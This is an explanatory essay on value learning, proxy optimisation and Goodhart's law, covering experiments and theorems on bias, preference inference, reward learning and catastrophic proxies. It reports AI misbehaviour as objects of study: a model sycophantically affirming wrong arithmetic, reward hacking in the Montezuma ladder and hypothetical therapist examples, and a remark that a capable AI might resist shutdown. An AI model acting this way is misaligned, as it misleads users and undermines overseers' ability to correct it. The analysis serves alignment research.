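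In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote slanted answers to political requests, from two progressive and two conservative points of view. Harris and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these answers in three ways: without labels, with labels naming the correct slant, and with shuffled labels. They then tested each version using the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training, and measured how evenly it treated opposing sides in 1,350 new pairs of requests.

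Correct labels gave an even-handedness score of 64.8%, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled ones. The model also refused fewer requests. But before this training, the same Llama model had scored 82.0% when simply told to be unbiased, although it refused more often. Training on the slanted data without labels thus lowered the score by about 32 percentage points, and correct labels prevented a little under half of that drop. Another Claude model did the scoring, so Harris and colleagues treat the results as only a rough indication.

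The second experiment tested sycophancy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model received a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer, which was wrong about half the time, and had to tell the user whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the imaginary judge was. The label gave the judge's suggestibility as a percentage, which ranged from 33% to 100% in training and was 0% in the test.

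| Training | Wrongly agreed (% of problems) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| No labels | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Correct labels | 21.6 | 73.8 |

The untrained model agreed with nearly all of the user's answers, though about half were wrong. Correct labels helped a lot on average, but the model learned to follow them in only six of nine runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

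The runs without labels are the closest test of the conjecture, and they do not support it. The average reward for agreeing with a wrong answer was 1, the same as for rejecting it, so the model could have adopted the honest rule without losing reward, but it did not. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the model began close to "always agree", which is an even simpler rule than "agree if the sum is right". Simplicity favoured the wrong behaviour even though the task required only primary-school arithmetic.

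The success with labels also required less extrapolation than the 0% label suggests. With any label below 67%, the honest answer already received a higher reward than agreement, so about half of the training range rewarded the intended behaviour. A harder test would use a judge unlike any in training. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model might treat the label as a clue to which real judge is present, and discount a description of an ideal judge that has never existed.

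### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

The Qwen model almost certainly knew that 3 + 4 is not 8 when it told users that it was. The labelled training provided only a reward for each verdict, which seems too little information to teach addition. It more likely taught the model when to base its answer on the sum. A model can likewise know what people value without acting on it, and Yudkowsky's claim about complexity has always been about the goals a machine would need to have.

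Harris and colleagues relate this to the distinction Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021 between a "direct translator", which reports what a model itself represents as true, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. Both can draw on the same knowledge. For the staff records assistant, the corresponding rules would be to protect people's privacy and safety, or to give whatever answer a reviewer would approve. A model that understands people better can follow either rule better, so better understanding doesn't by itself favour the intended one.

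Carlsmith's argument about repurposing has the same limit. If training can easily make the concept of privacy guide a model's behaviour, it can presumably do the same with the concept of a reviewer's approval just as easily. Approval also fits the data better than privacy does where reviewers make mistakes.

Belrose and Pope would question whether there is a separate fact about what motivates a model. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, and talk of its goals is a convenient summary of its behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the plan it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. A more powerful search would find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than make the system scheme to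 prevent lawsuits. So we can't always infer what a whole system will pursue from an "objective" inside it.

They conclude that a system that behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet has the right aims in every way that matters in practice. But a busy assistant is likely to meet many rare situations. Whether we describe the network as having goals or habits, something in it has to connect its representation of danger to what it does about the address.

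Designers can test whether an assistant acts on what it knows about privacy by giving it the same difficult request for someone's address twice, once as a question about what a careful records officer should do and once as a real task. If it answers the question poorly, it may not understand how consent and danger affect the decision, and better examples of both might help. If it correctly explains why the address must stay private but sends it anyway, it already has the concept, and more text about privacy is unlikely to help.

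## Why simplicity does not separate values from mistakes in human choices

A careful records officer is a useful standard only if someone has decided which of the officer's actions were careful and which were mistakes. In the staff records example, the designers decide this when they label the requests. People often fail to do what they value because they forget, hurry or misjudge, so a machine that learns values by watching them has to infer which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour can settle this, even when combined with a preference for simple explanations.

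Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from people's behaviour to the reward they seem to be pursuing. Copying the behaviour would be easier, but it would also reproduce their mistakes. A machine that had correctly inferred the reward could pursue it better than people do and act sensibly in unfamiliar situations.

### One action and three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R scores each action by how much the person values it, and the planner p turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with a person's behaviour π if p(R) = π.

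Consider a clerk who can either send a colleague's address to a caller or withhold it, and who sends it. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for sending | Reward for withholding | Predicted action | Best action by this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Send | Send |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Send | Withhold |
| Indifferent: sends whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Send | Either |

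All three pairs predict the clerk's action correctly, but a machine that tried to maximise the reward would act differently under each. If the colleague was in hiding, most people would explain the action with a fourth compatible pair: the clerk cares about her safety but was in a hurry and did not check her file.

The list of possible explanations is endless, because any reward can be paired with a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. Watching the clerk in more situations does not help, since each explanation can be extended to cover them. Even if the machine already knew what the person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the pairs would still fit equally well.

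This ignorance can lead to large regret. Let rewards run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible regret in a choice between two actions is 2. If the machine sends the address with probability q, its regret is 2q when sending is worth −1 and withholding is worth 1, and 2(1 − q) when the values are reversed. One of these is always at least 1, so no choice of q guarantees a regret below half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues.

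A better-known ambiguity remains even when the machine knows exactly how a person plans. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour then determines the reward only up to a shaping term, however rich the data. For any function h, one can add

γ × h(next situation) − h(current situation)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor, and the best behaviour stays the same. This is harmless as long as the environment does not change, because all these rewards recommend the same actions. The clerk's three pairs do not.

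### Why short descriptions do not help

The usual remedy for too many explanations is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its description length. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs are barely longer than that:

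- The planner ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour, and the reward is 0 for everything.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Each of these pairs adds only a few fixed instructions to the description of the behaviour. Reversing the signs in the reasonable pair, the one that matches people's own judgements about their values and mistakes, also takes just two minus signs and produces a pair with exactly the opposite values and the same behaviour.

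Suppose a simplicity rule halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, and reversing the values adds two bits. The reversed values then start out a quarter as probable as the true ones, and observing more behaviour never changes this ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. Two opposite sets of values are not interchangeable for a machine that acts on them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, by contrast, two theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, whichever is more probable.

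Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to contain detailed information about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between cultures and within them, and one person may change their mind after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a general rule for identifying mistakes, without success.

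These are good reasons to think that the reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the simplest way to generate the behaviour. People may have something like values and something like a planner, and the shortest program for their behaviour may run the planner on the values. The absurd pairs would then have to include that program, which would make them longer than the reasonable pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments do not rule this out. Even so, the difference would be only a few bits, and one of the absurd pairs would have the opposite values.

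### Dependence on the description language

A different description language could reverse a lead of a few bits. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim is false in a language that encodes the reasonable pair as the single symbol 0. They therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can run a planner on a reward, pick the highest-scoring action and reverse a sign. Ordinary programming languages can do this easily, but defining a reasonable language in general is an open problem.

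If a pretrained language model already represents what people are trying to do and needs only a pointer to that concept, it might work like a language in which the reasonable pair is short. The model would have learned its assumptions about mistakes from human writing, which often describes what someone meant to do and failed to do. But writing is also behaviour, so when the clerk writes "I should have checked", a learner has to assume that this is a sincere judgement and not just an excuse.

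The proof also applies only to Kolmogorov complexity, whereas training penalises other things, such as large weights. In a note on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an editor calls the argument suggestive for such penalties but says that the proof does not clearly extend to them. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a measure that adds running time to description length. The planner that ignores the reward still does well on this measure, because it only has to produce the behaviour once. Limiting only the reward's complexity does not help either, because that planner is paired with the simplest possible reward.

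### Adding assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning values from behaviour needs normative assumptions, not that it is hopeless. These are assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong, and observation alone cannot supply them. Most practical methods already make one. A common choice is noisy rationality, which assumes that people choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(value). If the clerk sends the address in 90% of similar cases, this assumption implies that sending is worth about 2.2 more than withholding, which is the natural logarithm of the 9-to-1 odds. The method can tolerate occasional slips, but it treats a consistent bad habit, such as never checking the file, as a preference. The Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models applies the same assumption to raters.

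Stronger assumptions allow a machine to infer more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the machine assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can identify the preferred action in each situation but generally nothing else about their preferences. If it assumes noisy rationality, it can bound the error in its estimate of the whole reward function, and the bound depends on how often the person was in each situation. But the paper acknowledges that nobody could be perfectly noisily rational, because that would require knowing the exact value of every action.

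People disagree about how many assumptions are enough. One commenter on Armstrong's post describes picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. They argue that this one example is enough to reject the reversed values, and that more examples would rule out most of the other harmful candidates. Armstrong replies that many candidates simpler than the reasonable one would remain, and that adding enough examples to exclude them all amounts to writing out the right answer by hand.

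The commenter is right that nobody has to build a machine without assumptions. But the knife example rules out the reversed values only for someone who assumes that people don't want to stab themselves, and other assumptions that seem obvious may be false. Another participant considers the assumption that people pursue their values better than chance. If human actions, through effects that nobody yet understands, were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, a machine with this assumption might infer that people wanted that future.

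People often read each other's aims correctly, or at least agree about them. Because their result applies to human observers as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions not learned from observation alone. A machine could try to adopt these assumptions by learning which actions people call mistakes. This would work best where people agree, and less well between cultures that explain the same behaviour differently.

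### Evidence other than ordinary behaviour

The way a person reaches a decision can also reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and has to choose whether to call or fold against Bob, who has been playing confidently. If Alice calls, she may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same action through different calculations. Someone who could inspect her thinking could tell which calculation she used, provided they knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob.

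Knowing an agent's full program is not always enough to determine what it values. Armstrong describes a simple agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch back. The agent's program is compatible with three interpretations. The agent may value pressing the first button, in which case flipping the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may value pressing the second, in which case flipping the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

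Experiments are another source of evidence. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and who may misperceive the results. If the user sees 40% of failures as successes, an option that works half the time will seem to work 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose option really works 70% of the time behaves identically, so an observer who sees only their choices can only guess which user is biased.

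Confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more when they are more confident, is easier to detect. The observer makes an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user stops choosing it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to reliably tell the two kinds of user apart. The same test can be useless for a bias that does not depend on confidence. Biechy and colleagues consider the test far too disruptive for real users and say that researchers should never fabricate outcomes for people.

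The experiment works because the observer assumes that the user is either unbiased or biased in one particular way. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the machine already has a complete description of how the person would respond to any experiment, so only further assumptions can narrow down the pairs.

### Means mistaken for ends

A wrong assumption about how people choose can produce a harmful reward even with unlimited data. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. If it treats vegetables as an end when they are only a means to health, it will serve her food she dislikes.

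Their main example has three states. An agent in the common state can stay or try to move on, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the instrumental goal, an unpleasant step with a reward of −1, where it can again stay or move on. Moving on leads to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. The value of a state includes the rewards that a person expects to follow from it. With ε at 0.01 and M at 100, the figures are:

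| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state | Mixture of 95% reward and 5% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.90 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

An agent that always moves on takes about 102 steps per round, 100 of them in the common state, and earns a true reward of 99. Its average of 0.97 per step is the best possible. But an agent that maximises the mixture stays at the instrumental goal for good, because staying earns 3.90 per step and moving on earns only about 1.02. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, a mixture with just over 2% value is enough to cause this.

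Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed share of value, however small, if ε is less than a third of the share and M is more than 9 divided by the share squared. For a share of 5%, that means ε below about 0.017 and M above 3,600. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the agent in the table fails when M is only 100.

They also show how a standard reward learner can produce such a reward. Suppose people compare two short clips that begin in the same state and end in different ones. They prefer the clip whose final state has the higher value, because they think about what will happen next. The learner assumes they judge only the rewards within each clip, so it attributes the whole preference to the reward of the final state. If a chain of comparisons connects all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant.

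An agent trained on this reward gets the worst return for any ε between 0 and 1 if M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone.

The learner fails even though it can give every state its own reward, has unlimited comparisons, and reaches the lowest possible loss on them, so limited capacity is not the cause. More data can expose the errors of a simplified solution, but this learner already predicts people's choices perfectly, and more comparisons of the same kind would fit the wrong reward just as well.

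Rewarding progress does not always cause this problem. With a shaping term, the agent gains credit when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves, so it gets almost no reward for staying. The learned reward instead gives the agent the state's value at every step.

Something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. Ibarz and colleagues reported in 2018 that an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could collect the learned reward for that position indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

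Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise wherever people can rarely repeat the outcome they want but can easily repeat an unrewarding step towards it. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to reward patients for briefly resisting a compulsion. It might keep prompting these short successes without curing the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming. But their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value.

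A learner could instead assume that people choose partly for later results, but it would then need to know what results they expect. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), separating a person's rewards from their beliefs requires further assumptions, such as that their beliefs match the true probabilities. If someone ate vegetables in the mistaken hope of curing an illness, a learner that assumed this would have to find another reason for the choice, and might conclude that they like vegetables.

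## What is lost when simplified values are optimised

A system with slightly wrong values may do little harm or a great deal, depending on how hard it searches for high-scoring options and which options it can reach. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 possible replies to a request. Its learned values score 999 of them correctly but give the highest score to the one disastrous reply. If the assistant draws two replies at random and sends the one with the higher score, it sends the disastrous reply 0.2% of the time. With the same values, it sends that reply 10% of the time if it draws 100, and every time if it compares all 1,000.

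### Weak and strong optimisation

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a general bound on the regret of a decision-maker who maximises a proxy. A simple version is

regret ≤ (how far the proxy underrates the best option) + (how far it overrates the chosen option)

The first term is small if the proxy scores the best option about right. The other term is harder to control, because an option can rank first by being good or by being overrated. The more options a system compares, the more likely it is to find one that the proxy badly overrates.

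This is one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives the example of a university department that measures its success in research by counting publications. At first the count and the research improve together. Later the department floods journals with variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. The length bias of reward models can have a similar effect on a language model's answers. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that stronger optimisation does not always worsen results on the true target. The effect depends on the measure, the environment and the choices available.

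A small geometric example shows how the same proxy can first help and then harm. Two attributes, a and b, can take any values on or inside a quarter circle of radius 1, so neither is negative and a² + b² is at most 1. The true value is 2a + b. Its maximum is about 2.24, at a = 0.89 and b = 0.45. Now suppose a system starts at a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 and tries to increase b alone:

| a | b (the proxy) | True value | Share of the best value |
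|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 67% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 89% |
| 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.57 | 70% |
| 0.14 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 57% |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 45% |

Until b reaches 0.8, the system can increase it without changing a, so the true value rises too. At 0.8 the system reaches the edge of the quarter circle, and from there it can increase b only by reducing a. The last step, from 0.99 to 1, raises the proxy by about 1% and lowers the true value by 12% of the best possible value.

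### Proxies that omit attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this pattern for any number of attributes. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. A cost function limits which combinations are feasible, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

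They first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were not, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final. This is why maximising b drives a to zero in the quarter circle.

An omitted attribute can fall to its minimum without disaster if that minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first, compactness, is that the states that the cost function allows and that are worth at least some chosen amount to the person form a closed and bounded set, however low that amount is. Roughly, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can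 fall far enough. When both hold, maximising the proxy eventually takes the true value below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses. They also prove a converse, that without compactness this result does not hold for some proxies.

An example from Neth illustrates the second condition. The true value is x + y, the proxy is x, and feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. If y cannot fall below 0, maximising x gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. If y can fall to −10, the robot lowers it that far because this frees enough resources to raise x by 0.07, to 4.32. The true value drops to about −5.7.

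Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but well-being is very hard to measure. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total for the attributes themselves is 20, with each at 5. If none can go below zero, maximising a proxy that counts only two of them brings those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, which started from a ranking with high diversity and well-being, the total rose at first, levelled off and then fell. It ended below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

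Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it does not ensure that optimisation makes anything worse. In his example with a floor of 0, a robot that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 raises the true value from 4 to 4.25, while one that starts at x = 3 and y = 3 lowers it from 6 to 4.25. Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any value function with a worst possible level, and proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

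He proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If the condition holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they are now. It is easier to check against a real case than compactness is. For the staff records assistant, checking it means deciding whether any amount of convenience could make up for having no protection at all for people in danger. Like the original theorem, though, the condition concerns only where optimisation ends up, not how soon the losses begin.

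### Changing the proxy over time

These results assume that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can then replace the proxy or switch the robot off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. They therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the proxy.

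The person can then choose the proxy's attributes by their sensitivity, which is the true value gained from a small increase in an attribute, divided by the resources needed for that increase. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small improvement in it also improves the true value. After each improvement, the person recalculates the sensitivities and updates the proxy. The robot must work slowly enough that the world does not change much between updates.

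In the quarter circle, the sensitivity of a is 1/a and that of b is 1/(2b). At a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, these are about 1.67 and 0.63, so the proxy should be a. The robot then moves along the edge, giving up b to gain a, and the two sensitivities become equal when a is twice b, which is the best point. A proxy with only one attribute can therefore lead to the best result if someone replaces the proxy or stops the robot at that point.

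With more attributes, this procedure guarantees improvement but may stop before the best state. To reach that state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the procedure with a restriction on side effects. At each step, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot must hold all the others constant. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone.

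Neth objects that calculating the sensitivities would require the person to measure every attribute and the true value. Someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The person also can't infer the true value from people's behaviour alone, given Armstrong and Mindermann's result on inferring preferences. Neth suggests the less demanding rule of stopping whenever things start getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. In the quarter circle, this would stop the system at about 89% of the best value. But this rule still requires people to notice a decline. The harm may appear only after a delay or have some other cause, and a capable AI system might resist being switched off.

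### Proxies that keep every attribute in a simpler form

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only proxies that leave attributes out, which Neth calls subset proxies. A proxy may instead include everything people care about but combine it too simply. For example, designers might use an unweighted sum when the true value is a weighted sum whose weights nobody knows. Neth considers the exclusion of such proxies a limitation of the model, but he still thinks subset proxies are worth studying.

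This matters for efficiency pressure, because a network could save capacity in either way. It might have no representation of consent at all, or it might represent consent, purpose and danger but weigh them against each other by a crude rule. The cost of either simplification depends on which combinations are feasible. The table compares three proxies for the true value 2a + b under three different limits:

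| Proxy | Quarter circle (a² + b² ≤ 1) | Triangle (a + b ≤ 1) | Square (a and b each ≤ 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b (equal weights) | 95% | 50–100% | 100% |
| a + 2b (weights reversed) | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| b alone | 45% | 50% | 33–100% |

Each figure is the share of the best possible value that remains after a system maximises the proxy. A range means several states tie for the highest proxy score but differ in true value. In the square, both attributes can be maximised together, so the weights make no difference. In the quarter circle, a wrong weight shifts the result gradually along the curve. In the triangle, the straight edge makes the best choice jump from one corner to the other as the weights change, so reversing them loses as much value as dropping attribute *a* completely.

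The loss also depends on which attribute a proxy omits. In the quarter circle, maximising a alone still yields 89% of the best value, more than maximising a proxy that includes both attributes but reverses their weights. The number of distinctions a representation preserves is therefore a poor measure of its fidelity. Judging fidelity also requires knowing how much each distinction matters and whether the system can trade it away.

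### Catastrophic proxies

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by Winter Cross and colleagues, examines whether a test before deployment can rule out dangerous values. The paper represents people's values as a function f, which scores every possible state of the world, and the agent's values as another function g. Developers deploy the agent if g is close enough to f by some standard, which they hope is strict enough to exclude every value function that would lead to bad outcomes.

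The paper defines an optimiser broadly, as any procedure that takes a value function that scores each state, a starting probability for each state and a level of power k, and returns new probabilities. At zero power the probabilities stay the same. As power grows, the expected score never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability goes to states whose scores are close to the maximum. One example, the Boltzmann optimiser, uses the same formula as the best policy in RLHF under a penalty with weight β, with the score in place of the reward and k in place of 1/β.

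A value function g is catastrophic for the human value function f if optimising g drives the expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the optimiser and starting probabilities. A weaker version requires only that the human value ends up at or below some chosen level η.

The paper's example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches, one for each of two trains. People want both trains to go straight. Turning slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

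| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values are correct for three of the four states. If all four start out equally likely, the crash has a 25% chance and the expected human value is 0.50. A Boltzmann optimiser with a power of 1 raises the chance of a crash to 31%, which lowers the expected value only to 0.49. With a power of 10, the chance is 70% and the expected value is 0.26. With a power of 50, they are 99% and about 0.01.

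When the number of states is finite, the developers' standard limits the share of states where f and g may differ. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic g can pass whenever that limit allows even one difference. The proof builds such a g by copying f and giving the worst state a perfect score, as in the railway table. A test excludes this g only if it requires g to match f in every state. A junction with 20 switches has over a million states, so developers would have to rule out a disagreement rate as low as one in a million.

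The result is less severe if people regard some states as perfect. A catastrophic g then has to lower the scores of all these states as well, because an optimiser might otherwise settle on one of them. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, g must be wrong about at least 101 of them, and a test that allows up to 10% disagreement would exclude it. (This version requires f to take at least three different values.)

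Most real quantities vary continuously, and Cross and colleagues show that no such test is strict enough for them. In this case, the test allows small differences between f and g everywhere, but large ones only in a small share of states. For any continuous f and any limits above zero, a catastrophic g still passes. They construct it by slightly lowering the highest scores and adding a narrow spike that rises to the maximum at the worst state. The spike can be as thin as necessary, so random tests will almost never land on it, but a powerful enough optimiser will find it. The theorem assumes that the tests are spread over a continuous range and not concentrated on single points.

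The last theorem addresses Neth's objection and concerns proxies that increase with every attribute people care about and differ from f only in how they trade the attributes off. Maximising such a proxy always leads to a state on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible states are bounded, maximising such a proxy can lower the human value to η exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less.

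For the proof, Cross and colleagues choose the least valuable point on the frontier. No other feasible state is at least as good in every attribute and better in one, so they can draw a curved surface that touches the feasible region only at that point. They then construct a proxy with this surface as a contour, so that the proxy reaches its maximum there. In the quarter circle, the frontier is the whole arc, and its least valuable point is a = 0 and b = 1. A proxy that values both attributes can therefore do as badly as one that ignores a, leaving only 45% of the best value. But it cannot do worse, so it cannot end at a = 0 and b = 0, as a fully catastrophic proxy would.

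The paper's restaurant example has the same form. An agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. A complete list of what people care about is not enough to protect everything on it, although it does prevent outcomes that are worse in every respect. Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value mostly remove a component altogether, so this theorem extends the concern to minds that have every component but weight them wrongly.

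### How likely such proxies are

These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training would find one. Cross and colleagues themselves describe the function with the spike as not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible g.

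Simplicity bias seems an obvious basis for such an estimate. The spiked function is "f, except that state x gets the top score", and specifying one state among a million takes about 20 bits in an ordinary programming language. If every extra bit halves a function's probability, the spiked function is roughly a million times less likely than f. Simplicity bias would then protect against the catastrophes in these proofs, because the functions that cause them add an arbitrary exception to the true values and so are more complex.

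However, like any description length, the estimate depends on the language used. Cross and colleagues therefore conclude that a useful result would need a stronger assumption about which language corresponds to training. For a neural network, this would mean knowing how much capacity a given architecture with given starting weights needs to represent f and each of its rivals.

Even with a known language, the calculation would leave out the functions simpler than f, which simplicity bias favours. Whether these functions are dangerous depends on which states they score highest. The rule of sharing information with any verified employee might do little harm if the assistant only answers the requests it receives. It could do much more harm in a system that tries to complete as many verified requests as possible, since such a system might encourage people to make requests.

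Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to go beyond existence. They ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to be safe on average. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that lies between two baselines. One baseline is the performance of an agent that knows nothing, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other, much lower, is what happens when a very capable agent maximises a random goal. Their bound is

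information needed ≥ D / p

where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of maximising a random goal. The division by p reflects the need for alternatives. If each safe outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the proxy has to identify about a million of them.

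The size of this requirement varies widely with the inputs. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and maximising a random goal gives about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits, and if p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which would be easy to supply. For a coding agent, however, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

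The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. A learner could then never generalise, which neural networks do well, and a pretrained model's knowledge of people would not help it. In a second theorem, the researchers let groups of outcomes share a value but keep the groups independent. They argue that this grouping would not reduce the requirement much, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. Their result therefore shows that catastrophe is the normal outcome for a learner that cannot generalise between groups, which may be very different from a language model.

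### Limits on optimisation

If the error in a proxy cannot be removed, developers can still limit how strongly a system pursues the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can work even when the proxy contains very little information. For any amount of information above zero, some proxy and some level of optimisation together do better than an agent that knows nothing, as long as the choices open to that agent sometimes differ in value. They call this Goldilocks' Law. They limit optimisation by penalising the system for moving away from a starting policy, as developers do in RLHF.

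The theorem does not show where the right level lies. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where more optimisation starts to do harm. They conclude that general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on optimisation. But if that point is unknown, any limit may be too loose to prevent a disaster or so tight that it loses most of the benefit.

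Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilisers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the replies a careful clerk might send, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks at random from the best fraction q, such as the top 10%, rather than always choosing the action with the highest score.

This limits the expected harm however inaccurate the proxy is. Restricting the choice to a fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the proxy gives every harmful action a top score. With q at 10%, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most ten times the clerk's.

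The assistant with 1,000 replies illustrates this loss. Suppose the base distribution makes all replies equally likely, the 999 ordinary ones have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the disastrous one has a value of −100.

| Fraction q | Chance of the disastrous reply | Average value of the ordinary replies | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (random choice) | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
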